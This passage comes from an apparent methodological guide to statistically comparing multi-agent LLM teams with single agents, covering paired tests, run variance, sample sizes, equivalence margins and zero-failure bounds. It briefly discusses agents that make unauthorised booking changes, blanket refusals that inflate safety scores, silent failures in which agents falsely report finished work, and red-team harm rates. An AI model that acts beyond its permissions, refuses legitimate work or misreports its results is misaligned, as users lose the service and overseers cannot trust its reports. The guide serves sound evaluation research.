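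The first consequential error is the hardest entry to get right, because it depends on what would have happened without the error. Huang and colleagues tested this by restarting runs from an error, once with the original step and once with a corrected one. For one team answering exam questions, 42.0% of failed runs succeeded when restarted with the corrected step, compared with 1.0% with the original step. These errors had been labelled as not decisive, yet many of them evidently mattered. On a set of school maths problems, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when restarted with the original step, and only 49.4% with the corrected one. Such a test therefore needs restarts with the original step as a control. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, so some of them may simply have supplied the answer.

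### An agent's place in the chain

Teams of agents often pass work along a chain, and an early error can make a later agent look unreliable. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments. The agent that maintained help articles had the lowest pass rate of the eight operational agents, but it often came last in the chain. It passed considerably more often when it received the task first. Many of its failures later in the chain began when another agent did not pass on the task, left out part of the article or sent the wrong information.

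Coders should record where an error began as well as where it became visible. Bai and colleagues did this by finding the first agent whose output showed the problem. In one case, the planner did not mention that a program should restrict which files a user could open. The engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the result. This should count as one error that started with the planner, with a note that the reviewer missed it. Counting it as three errors would make the team look worse than a single agent that left out the same restriction.

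### The code sheet for the invented example

The travel company's developers compare the team with the single agent that makes six attempts, since both use 18,000 tokens per request. They will code all 60 requests that the team failed, all 64 that the single agent failed, and 40 randomly chosen successes from each system, which makes 204 traces. Two people code every trace with this sheet:

| Invented example: field | Entry |
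|---|---|
| Trace number | A random number, with agents' names removed |
| First consequential error | One of the seven shared error categories, coordination failure, or none; and the step where it began |
| Other errors | Category and step for each |
| Repair | By the agent that made the error, by another agent, by ordinary software, or not at all |
| Ending | Finished, early stop, exhausted budget or unfinished run |
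| Confidence | Sure or unsure |
| Guess | Team or single agent |

Coders see only the attempt that the selector kept, because if they saw all six they would know that the output came from the single agent. If the selector rejected a correct attempt and kept a wrong one, a script records a missed check afterwards.

The developers use a script, rather than the coders, to find unauthorised changes. Before the runs, they mark the 60 requests that could lead to one and list the changes each customer is entitled to. The script then compares the bookings database before and after every run of both systems. It reports changes in the kept attempt separately from changes in discarded ones, because a discarded attempt never touches a real booking.

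In one invented trace, a customer asks to move to a later flight. The Planner reads that the fare allows no changes but leaves this out of its plan. The Executor prepares the change, the Reviewer refuses it, and the two repeat this until the budget runs out. The coders record a coordination failure that began with the Planner, and record that the run ended because the budget was exhausted. The script finds no unauthorised change. If a single agent had read the same rule, forgotten it and moved the booking, the coders would record lost context, and the script would report an unauthorised change.

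## Sample size, repeated runs and statistical tests

In the invented example, the team of agents solved 16 more requests than the single agent. Chance affects this lead because the developers could have drawn different requests, and each system might have behaved differently on another run.

### Testing paired results

Both systems attempted the same 200 requests, which makes this a paired design. The 100 requests that both solved and the 36 that both failed favour neither system. The comparison therefore depends on the other 64, of which the team alone solved 40 and the single agent alone solved 24.

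McNemar's exact test uses only these disagreements. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The *p*-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. If one system alone solves *b* tasks and the other alone solves *c*, *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) gives the formula as

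*p* = 2 × Σ C(*b* + *c*, *k*) / 2^(*b* + *c*), summed from *k* = 0 to the smaller of *b* and *c*, and capped at 1.

The chance of 24 or fewer heads in 64 tosses is about 3%, so the two-sided *p*-value is about 0.06. The eight-point lead on 200 tasks is therefore not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

A common approximation divides *b* − *c* by √(*b* + *c*). Here that is 16 / 8 = 2, which gives a *p*-value of 0.046, below the 0.05 threshold, whereas the exact test's is above it. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a real case from a public leaderboard, where the *p*-value for the difference between two models' scores was 0.049 by the approximation and 0.054 by the exact test. When results are this close to the threshold, a confidence interval is more informative than a verdict on significance. If *d* is the share of tasks on which the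 systems disagree and *δ* is the difference in scores, the standard error of the difference is √((*d* − *δ*²) / *n*). For the invented example this is √((0.32 − 0.0064) / 200), or 4.0 points, so the approximate 95% interval for the team's true advantage runs from a negligible 0.2 points to 15.8 points, about twice the difference the developers saw.

The fairer comparison is with the single agent that makes six attempts, which solved 136 requests on the same token budget:

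| Invented example: the team against | Only the team solves it | Only the single agent solves it | Team's lead (95% interval) | Exact *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40 | 24 | 8 points (0.2 to 15.8) | 0.06 |
| Six attempts and a selector | 30 | 26 | 2 points (−5.3 to 9.3) | 0.69 |

When two systems answer the same questions, ignoring the pairing can hide a real difference. In its main results, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* treats a system as tied with the best one if their 95% intervals overlap. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored 33.1% and the sequential team 28.7%. Their intervals, calculated from the counts, overlap (30.4% to 35.8% and 26.1% to 31.3%). But the single agent solved 124 questions that the team missed, while the team solved 72 that the single agent missed, and McNemar's test on those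 counts gives a *p*-value below 0.001.

### Variation between runs

An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Setting the model's temperature to zero, as developers often do to remove randomness from its choice of tokens, doesn't reliably prevent this. Rounding and the way servers group requests still cause tiny differences in the calculations, and one changed word can change the agent's later steps.

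Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' scores vary between repeated runs. They ran 12 configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory, and only the run that searched the directory fixed the bug.

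*WatchPoint* (2026) contains an accidental experiment of the same kind. Two of its configurations were identical until after the first attempt, yet 113 of 980 first attempts (11.5%) passed in one and failed in the other. At that rate, two runs of the same system on 200 tasks would differ on 23 of them, and one run would lead by about four tasks on average, the same as the team's lead over the six-attempt agent in the invented example.

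Some tasks are much less stable than others. When *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration five times on 32 test scenarios, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 varied. The grader can also add noise. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested whether four small models refused harmful requests. Between runs at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of the requests changed label, and some of those changes came from the model that assigned the labels. Grading a sample of outputs twice shows how much noise the grader adds.

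### More tasks or more runs

Repeating runs reduces only one of the two kinds of chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates them. If each system attempts *n* tasks *K* times, the variance of the measured difference is

(*ω*² + *σ*²_A / *K* + *σ*²_B / *K*) / *n*.

Here *ω*² measures how much the true difference between the systems varies from task to task, and *σ*²_A and *σ*²_B measure how much each system's result varies between runs of the same task. Adding tasks shrinks every term, while adding runs shrinks only the last two.

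In Miller's example, *ω*² is 1/9 and both *σ*² terms are 1/6. With 198 tasks and one run each, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 13.2 points. Running each task ten times lowers this to 7.5 points. By the same formula, using those 1,980 runs per system on 1,980 different tasks would lower it to 4.2 points. New tasks are therefore a better use of a fixed number of runs, if they cost no more than repeats.

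New tasks are often harder to add than repeated runs, because someone has to write each task and a way to grade it, or because the benchmark is fixed. Repeated runs are then worthwhile, especially if the two systems are similar. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that variation between runs usually exceeds variation between questions in paired comparisons of models. On HumanEval's 164 problems, averaging over many answers lowered the smallest statistically significant difference from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. The gain from averaging could be smaller when comparing a team with a single agent, because they may differ more from task to task than two similar models do. A pilot with several runs per task can estimate all three terms of Miller's formula.

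Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement about 36. These numbers account only for variation between runs, so they apply to claims about those particular 500 bugs. In its guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The institute's announcement, *New Report*, calls these "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval, and it is what a company needs to estimate if it wants to know how a team will handle next year's customers.

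### Intervals grouped by task

Five runs of 200 requests produce 1,000 results, but they are still results on 200 requests. An analysis that treats them as 1,000 independent tasks will give an interval that is too narrow. To avoid this:

1. For each task, average each system's results over its runs and subtract one average from the other. Call the result *D*ᵢ.
2. Divide the standard deviation of the *D*ᵢ by √*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks. This is the standard error.
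3. If tasks come in related groups, such as several bugs from one program, use the groups instead. Add up *D*ᵢ − *D̄* within each group, where *D̄* is the overall average, square each group's sum, add the squares, take the square root and divide by *n*.
4. The 95% interval is *D̄* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With only a dozen or so groups it should be somewhat wider.

The third step can greatly increase the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the grouped standard error was three times the ordinary one.

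Repeated runs on the same tasks can agree closely even when a system's lead varies widely between benchmarks. In Fu and colleagues' results, EvoAgent led the single agent by 3.0, 3.2 and 3.0 points in three runs on the same tasks. By benchmark, its average lead ranged from −12.2 points on AIME, a maths competition, to +16.3 points on BIG-Bench Hard. If each of the ten benchmarks counts as one observation, the average lead is 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from about −4.3 to +6.6. EvoAgent clearly did better on this collection of tasks, but we can't infer much from that about how it would do on other kinds of task.

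### Planning the number of tasks

Researchers can work out how many tasks they need from the smallest difference that would matter and the share of tasks on which they expect the systems to disagree. For one run per task, Kotawala's formula comes to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*².

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the test detects a true difference of size *δ*.

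Suppose the travel company decides that a lead of less than five points over the six-attempt agent would not justify maintaining three agents. The two systems disagreed on 56 of the 200 requests, so *d* is 0.28. Detecting a five-point lead would take 7.85 × (0.28 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 870 requests. A 10-point difference would take about 210, and a 2-point difference about 5,500. The original 200 requests were therefore enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points or more.

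Many general-purpose sample-size calculators assume that the two systems attempted different tasks. Kotawala shows that a common shortcut for adapting their results to a paired design gives half the correct number of tasks with three widely used tools. In one example, it gave 515 tasks when the test needed 1,028.

### When one agent "matches" a team

The *p*-value of 0.69 for the comparison between the six-attempt agent and the team does not show that the agent is as good as the team. A test with a small enough sample will miss almost any difference. To show that two systems are equivalent, researchers have to state a margin in advance, the largest difference they would treat as unimportant, and then show that the true difference is probably smaller.

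The usual equivalence test calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. If the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero, the systems are equivalent by this standard. Sceptics of multi-agent systems usually need to show only non-inferiority, the weaker claim that the single agent is not worse than the team by more than the margin. They don't need to rule out the single agent being better, since that would also favour using the simpler, cheaper system.

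In the invented example, the 90% interval for the team's lead over the six-attempt agent runs from −4.2 to +8.2 points. With a margin of five points, the developers can't claim that the two systems are equivalent or that the agent is non-inferior to the team, because the team might be eight points better. They also can't claim that the team is better. The same caution applies to their role ablation.

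Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found none with a numerical margin set in advance. In Singh's own experiment, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 maths problems but disagreed on 17.7% of them, so similar totals can hide many differences that cancel out.

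*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* claims that one agent can match a team, and supports this with averages and standard deviations from three trials. The standard deviations describe how much scores vary between runs, but a reader also needs to know how much worse the agent could be on other tasks. If the agent and the team disagreed on 10% of problems, it would take about 1,550 problems, with one run each, to show that the agent is at most two percentage points worse. HumanEval, one of the paper's benchmarks, has 164. The results make it plausible that one agent comes close to the team, but they are much stronger evidence against a large loss than against a small one.

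Assuming the true difference is zero, a non-inferiority test needs (1.645 + 0.84)² × *d* / *m*² tasks, where *m* is the margin. The travel company would need about 690 requests for a margin of five points. Singh also uses this formula for equivalence, but it gives an equivalence test only about 60% power, because the result has to pass a test on each side. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 restores the power to 80% and raises the travel company's requirement to about 960 requests.

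*PRIME* (2026) handles an underpowered test well. Its plan required 80% power for a test of equivalence between agents, but the test had 70.8%. The paper therefore draws no conclusion about equivalence, as the plan specified for that case.

### Many comparisons and the best of several teams

A study that compares two systems on ten categories of failure, with no real difference in any of them, has about a 40% chance of finding at least one *p*-value below 0.05 if the tests are independent. Holm's correction keeps that chance at or below 5%. It works as follows:

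1. Sort the *p*-values of all *m* tests from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 / *m*, the next with 0.05 / (*m* − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first one that is above its limit. That result and all the later ones are not significant.

Suppose the two smallest of ten *p*-values are 0.004 and 0.03. The first is significant because it is below 0.05 / 10, or 0.005. The second is above 0.05 / 9, or about 0.0056, so it is not significant, although it would have been on its own. The correction has to cover every comparison the researchers ran, including those they leave out of the paper.

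Bonferroni's and Holm's corrections for multiple comparisons both remain valid when tests are related, although they become stricter than necessary. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* makes 23 comparisons without such a correction, partly on the mistaken grounds that Bonferroni's, the simplest, assumes independent tests. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) is a better model because it names seven main comparisons, corrects them with Holm's method, groups its intervals by task, and sets a non-inferiority margin before the analysis.

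Picking the best of several teams after seeing the scores tends to overstate that team's advantage. Suppose six teams are all as good as the single agent, and the errors in their scores are independent, with a standard error of three points. The best of the six will lead the single agent by almost four points on average. Fu and colleagues' results show how unreliable such a choice can be. EvoAgent was the best team on their ten benchmarks, but in a single run on GAIA it scored 36.4%, slightly below the single agent's 37.6%. The best team on GAIA was Jarvis with 46.7%, and Jarvis had trailed the single agent by seven points on the ten benchmarks. Researchers should choose the team on trial tasks and then test only that team on new ones. Otherwise, they should report all the teams and correct for the number of comparisons.

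### Registering the plan

Researchers can easily rerun an agent experiment with another prompt, model or scoring rule, so they can try many versions and report the one that worked. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an initial number sways a model's later estimate. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across versions.

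Vaccaro proposes publishing the study plan before collecting the data. The plan states the main outcome, the test and the rule for interpreting its result. It also records the exact models and prompts, the rules for retries and exclusions, and how many versions the researchers tried beforehand. Researchers can depart from the plan later if they report the changes in the paper. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), for example, discloses that it dropped one agent from an experiment because that agent never showed the failure under study in 120 pilot runs.

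The plan should count unfinished runs as failures, because leaving them out can reverse a result, as it did for the enforced message format in Yang and colleagues' study. The software in *AgentSLABench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) ends any run that exceeds its budget and records it as a failure.

The travel company's developers treat their 200 requests as a pilot and register a second test:

| Invented example: item | Registered decision |
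|---|---|
| Main outcome | Share of requests solved, by the team and by the six-attempt agent, with 18,000 tokens per request each |
| Sample | 1,000 new requests, drawn at random with at most one per customer; one run of each system |
| Difference that matters | Five points, also used as the equivalence margin |
| Main test | McNemar's exact test at the 5% level, with a 95% interval |
| Claim of equivalence | Only if the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 points |
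| Other comparisons | The team without roles, and each failure category, with Holm's correction |
| Unfinished runs | Unsolved, unless the model provider's servers fail, in which case both systems repeat the request |
| History | The results on the first 200 requests, and every prompt and team design tried so far |

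## What a count of zero failures shows

A test can easily miss a failure that happens only occasionally. The travel company's developers searched the team's runs for unauthorised changes to bookings, found none, and concluded that the Reviewer prevents them. A count of zero puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit may be too high to support their conclusion.

### The largest rate that fits a zero

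Suppose that a failure occurs with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never occurs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the true rate were above this value, *n* trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. This is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so the bound is close to 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

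| Trials without a failure | Exact bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The true rate could still have been as high as 0.4% in a large series or 12% in a small one.

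The same arithmetic applies to red teaming, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from July, calculated how often a model with a given harm rate would pass a test without a single harmful answer:

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
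| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Zero failures on it is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but a model with a rate of 0.1% would also have zero failures more often than not. Bounding the rate at 0.1% takes nearly 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight test suites in the paper contains.

Kaur also measures how much a test with no failures should change someone's mind. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a run of 520 prompts with no failures is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. If the failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate. A test with no failures is therefore much weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones.

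### Four other explanations for a zero

Even a low bound does not show why the failure was absent. Besides prevention, a zero can have these explanations:

- **Too few opportunities.** Most of the test cases could not have produced the failure.
- **Failures not detected.** The failure occurred, but the checker or annotator missed it.
- **A base model that would not have failed anyway.** The same model makes no such mistakes when it works alone.
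- **Chance.** The failure occurs at a low rate and happened not to occur in this sample.

More than one of them can apply to the same result.

### Too few opportunities

In the invented example, only 60 of the 200 requests could have led to an unauthorised change, so observing none puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 4.9% for those requests. Counting all 200 would lower the bound to 1.5%, but the other 140 would have produced no unauthorised changes with any system. Yang and Shi's customer-service benchmark has the same limitation, since a wrongful write was possible in only 3 of its 50 retail tasks.

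An agent can also fail before it reaches the dangerous step. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) tested agents on realistic tasks that included a chance to do harm. Its language-model judge classified 35% to 49% of the tasks as failing before that point, typically because the agent could not navigate a website, log in or use a tool correctly. Counting those runs as safe would make a less capable agent look safer. The paper therefore calculates unsafe rates only from runs that reached the risk, and these rates ranged from 49% to 73%.

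That solution complicates comparisons, because a team and a single agent may reach the risky step on different tasks. Researchers should use the opportunities they labelled in advance as the main denominator and also report how many of these each system reached. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in business multi-agent systems, sensibly does not count unassessed outcomes as zeros and reports no rate when there were no eligible cases.

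An agent can also have zero failures because it refuses to act. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents when some of the evidence they need is missing, points out that refusing every operation can give an agent a perfect safety score. A paper therefore has to report the number of legitimate requests completed next to the count of failures.

Misro, Sharma and Gowda (2026), in *Veritas-RPM*, report several zeros based on very few opportunities. Their multi-agent system screens alerts from patients whom hospitals monitor at home, and it is meant to suppress the false alarms. They tested it on 98 simulated false alarms, of which it suppressed 82. Five of its six specialist agents made no errors on the cases in their own fields:

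| Specialist | Cases | Errors | Exact 95% upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow heart rate | 2 | 0 | 78% |
| Night-time readings | 3 | 0 | 63% |
| Physical activity | 8 | 0 | 31% |
| Chronic lung disease | 13 | 0 | 21% |
| Sensor faults | 23 | 0 | 12% |

Misro and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest groups cannot support broad claims. For the specialists with two and three cases, they give 95% intervals for the success rate of 34% to 100% and 44% to 100%. (They use a two-sided approximation, so these limits differ from the exact bounds in the table.)

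The more serious limitation is that all 98 alerts were false alarms, so a program that suppressed every alert would have scored 100%. The worst mistake such a system can make is to suppress an alert about a real emergency, and it could not have made that mistake in this test.

The design guaranteed another of the paper's zeros. No case ended without a decision, because the last agent had to either suppress the alert or pass it to staff. When it had to settle conflicts between specialists, it wrongly passed 9 of 30 false alarms to staff. The study also had no baseline, although the researchers plan to compare the system with a single language model on 200 real cases.

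### Failures that nobody detected

If a checker detects a share *s* of real failures, the chance of recording none in *n* opportunities is (1 − *sp*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true failure rate. The upper bound on *p* is therefore the ordinary bound divided by *s*. In the invented example, suppose the developers' script detects only 70% of unauthorised changes. Zero recorded changes in 60 opportunities then gives an upper bound of 4.9% / 0.7, or about 7%.

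Detection can be much worse than that. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, found that about 75% of failures were silent, meaning that the system returned a plausible but unusable answer and raised no error. If unauthorised changes were silent as often and the developers relied on error messages, they would detect about 25% of them, and finding zero in 60 would be consistent with a true rate of almost 20%.

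Language-model judges miss failures too. In *OpenAgentSafety*, the judge and a set of fixed rules rarely disagreed. When they did, the judge had usually rated a run safe even though the rules detected a harmful change, such as a leaked document.

Researchers can estimate the detection rate by giving the checker known failures, a simple form of fault injection. This estimate is also uncertain. If the script found 14 of 20 planted changes, its true detection rate could be as low as about 49%, which would raise the bound for the invented example to about 10%. That bound is more cautious than an ordinary 95% bound because it assumes the worst plausible value for both quantities. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* identifies this compounding of pessimistic assumptions as a weakness of the rule of three.

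### Counting the single agent on the same cases

A zero cannot be credited to a team if the same model would have made no such mistakes alone. Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *PresenceBench*, show how much models can differ. They tested whether four models adapt their answers when told how focused or tired a user is. People also checked 360 cases for serious safety failures, such as advising someone with symptoms of a stroke to wait until tomorrow:

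| Model | Safety failures in 90 cases |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |

GPT-5.6 Terra had no safety failures in these cases, so if a team built on it also had none, the model alone could explain the result. The model's zero count is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 4.0%, based on the study's two-sided interval.

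A medical example shows why a count of zero needs a comparison. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a hypothetical new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before an X-ray. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction. The old agent causes serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The upper bound for the new agent is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. The old agent would also have produced no serious reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time, so the count of zero barely distinguishes the two agents.

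In the invented example, the script finds unauthorised changes in two of the single agent's 60 opportunities and in none of the team's. This is the single agent that makes six attempts, and the count covers only the attempt that the selector kept. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance would divide the failures at least this unevenly if the systems were equally likely to fail. The two-sided *p*-values for different counts are:

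| Single agent's failures in 60, if the team has none | Fisher's *p* |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.057 |
| 6 | 0.027 |

Two failures against none is therefore very weak evidence. The single agent would have had to fail at least six times for a *p*-value below 0.05. Fisher's test treats the two sets of requests as separate. McNemar's exact test, which uses the pairing, gives almost the same values here (0.50 for two failures and 0.03 for six).

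*PresenceBench* also shows how fragile such differences are. The models had 6 safety failures in 72 cases when they received the user's state and instructions on how to adapt, and 1 in 72 when they received neither. Fisher's test gives a *p*-value of 0.116, and Holm's correction for the other safety comparisons raises this to 0.579. Without that one failure, the uncorrected *p*-value would have been about 0.03. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues treat the imbalance as a reason for further study and do not claim that the instructions made the models less safe.

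A zero means more when the baseline fails often. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) counted silent failures, in which an agent reports that a faulty computer-aided design is done. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 7 in 39 attempts when working in a single pass, and none in 39 in a multi-agent pipeline with a checker. Fisher's test gives a *p*-value of about 0.01, so chance is a much less likely explanation here than in the invented example. But across all four models, the pipeline had 4 silent failures in 156 attempts, while a condition that enforced the use of checking tools had 5 and the single-pass agents had 22. Checking clearly helped, but these results give little reason to credit a separate checking agent.

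### How likely chance is

If an unprotected agent makes an unauthorised change on 3% of opportunities, the chance that it makes none in the invented example's 60 opportunities is 0.97⁶⁰, or 16%. If the script detects only 70% of the changes, the chance of recording none rises to 28%. The developers could therefore easily have recorded zero changes even if the Reviewer did nothing useful.

Zero failures is still some evidence that the Reviewer helps, if the 3% rate is right. If the Reviewer halved that rate to 1.5%, the probability of zero failures in 60 would be 40%, which is 2.5 times as high as without the Reviewer. If it stopped every unauthorised change, zero failures would be certain, or about six times as likely as without it. Both ratios depend on the failure rate without the Reviewer, and two failures in 60 give only a rough estimate of that rate.

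An estimate can include reliable earlier data. Winkler and colleagues use Bayesian statistics, starting with a probability distribution for the rate (the prior) and updating it with the results. For the new contrast agent, they chose a prior with an average equal to the old agent's rate and a 95% chance that the new rate was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper 95% limit was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% without the prior.

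Most of that improvement came from the prior. A developer who starts by assuming that the Reviewer works will get a low bound from very little data. Even priors meant to express ignorance can give different bounds when no failures are observed. Winkler and colleagues found that, after ten trials without a failure, the upper limit could be anywhere from almost zero to 24%, depending on which of these priors they used. A Bayesian bound on a team's failure rate is therefore useful only if the paper justifies the prior and shows how the bound changes under other reasonable priors.

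### Picking the failure after seeing the results

Many possible failures are absent from any sample. If a team can fail in 20 independent ways, each with a 3% probability per opportunity, and a test includes 60 opportunities for each, then any one failure has a 16% chance of being absent. The chance that at least one of the 20 is absent is 97%, and on average about three are. Picking an absent failure after reading the results is therefore not evidence that the design prevents it, because there would almost always be one to pick even if the design prevented nothing.

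*Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) sorted the failures of three multi-agent systems into seven types. Each system had a rate of 0% for four of the seven. SWE-Agent, for example, had no decomposition errors, while these made up 34% of AutoGen-Code's failures. A writer could easily invent a reason why a system's design explains any of these zeros, but some of them probably reflect the systems' tasks. Neither of the two coding systems made an error in querying metrics, perhaps because their work rarely required it.

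A prediction made in advance is different because it can turn out to be wrong. If the developers name unauthorised changes before the test and one occurs, they can't switch to another kind of failure. Yang and Shi named wrongful writes in advance and then had to report no detectable reduction. *Done Is Not Correct* specified two comparisons beforehand, of the single-pass agents with each of the two conditions that included checking, and the zero for DeepSeek-V3.2 was not one of them. The pipeline had no silent failures with two of the four models, but it had one with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three with Qwen 3.7-Max, so reporting only the zeros would have exaggerated its reliability.

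*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends including a run in a multi-agent comparison only if its trace shows that the agents coordinated as designed. It adds that researchers must declare this rule before the runs, since a rule written afterwards selects runs by their behaviour or outcome. Researchers must also decide beforehand which requests count as opportunities for failure. Otherwise, after an unauthorised change, they may be tempted to decide that the request was ambiguous and should not have been in the test.

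An unexpected zero can still suggest a hypothesis, but testing it requires new data. In the invented example, before collecting the 1,000 new requests, the developers add to their registered plan a prediction that the team will make fewer unauthorised changes than the six-attempt agent. About 300 of the new requests should offer an opportunity for such a change. If the single agent's true rate is 3% and the team's is zero, the single agent has a nearly 90% chance of failing at least six times, enough for a *p*-value below 0.05 before any correction for other comparisons. If the team again has no failures, the upper bound on its rate will be about 1%.

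### Trials that are not independent

The bound assumes that trials are independent. Test cases often share a template, a customer or a database record, so an agent that handles one correctly will probably handle the others. This makes a count of zero more likely at any given average failure rate, so the true upper bound is higher than the formula gives.

Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect. If the cases come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group, the effective number of trials is roughly

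*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Suppose the 60 opportunities in the invented example fall into six groups of ten similar requests, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. They then give about as much information as 32 independent trials, and the bound rises from 4.9% to about 9%. This is an approximation. For a published bound, Kaur recommends a model that represents the grouping directly, such as the beta-binomial, which lets the failure rate vary between groups.

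*Done Is Not Correct* reports that its single-pass agents failed silently in 14.1% of attempts. The 95% interval is 9.5% to 20.4% if the attempts are independent, but a wider 5.8% to 24.4% if the calculation groups them by task.

Very large simulations can contain few independent trials. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested a method for detecting faults in the parts of a simulated decision system. They ran 3,456,000 simulated episodes, but to measure how often the method reported a fault in a healthy part, they counted each part once, which left 20 independent units. They found no false reports in the 20, which gave an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-report rate. Treating every episode as an independent trial would have suggested a rate below one in a million. They set the highest acceptable bound at 20% before the test, so they could not adjust the standard to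 the result.

Repeated runs don't add new opportunities either. If the team handled the 60 requests five times without a failure, the travel company's developers would still have only 60 different opportunities, not 300.

In adaptive red teaming, the tester changes each prompt in response to the previous answer, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred connected prompts. An independent repeat must start again with a different expert or random seed and share no information with the first campaign.

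### Conditions that change after the test

The bound applies to cases like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another red-team benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries to see how far test prompts can differ from ordinary use. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries on a similarity scale based on the words in the prompts. A benchmark result with no failures therefore needs further argument before anyone applies it to ordinary use. The comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary users.

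At the travel company, a new fare type, a different model or a customer who tries to trick the agents could each cause failures that did not occur with last year's requests. A new model can also affect the comparison, because it may make fewer unauthorised changes on its own. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends retesting the single-agent baseline with each important release. Otherwise, the company may credit the team of agents with an improvement that came from the model.

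The checker can go out of date too. Zhu and Chang's detector compared current data with a reference from one level of customer demand. It raised no alarms in 15 fault-free samples from that level. In fault-free samples from other levels, it raised 15 alarms out of 15 when demand was lower and 14 out of 15 when demand was higher. These alarms correctly signalled that the reference no longer applied, but counting them as faults would have been wrong.

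### Estimating very rare failures

Ordinary random testing becomes impractical for very rare failures. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million trials. Eungyeup Kim, Chenchen Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reduce the number of trials by concentrating on the inputs most likely to cause failures.

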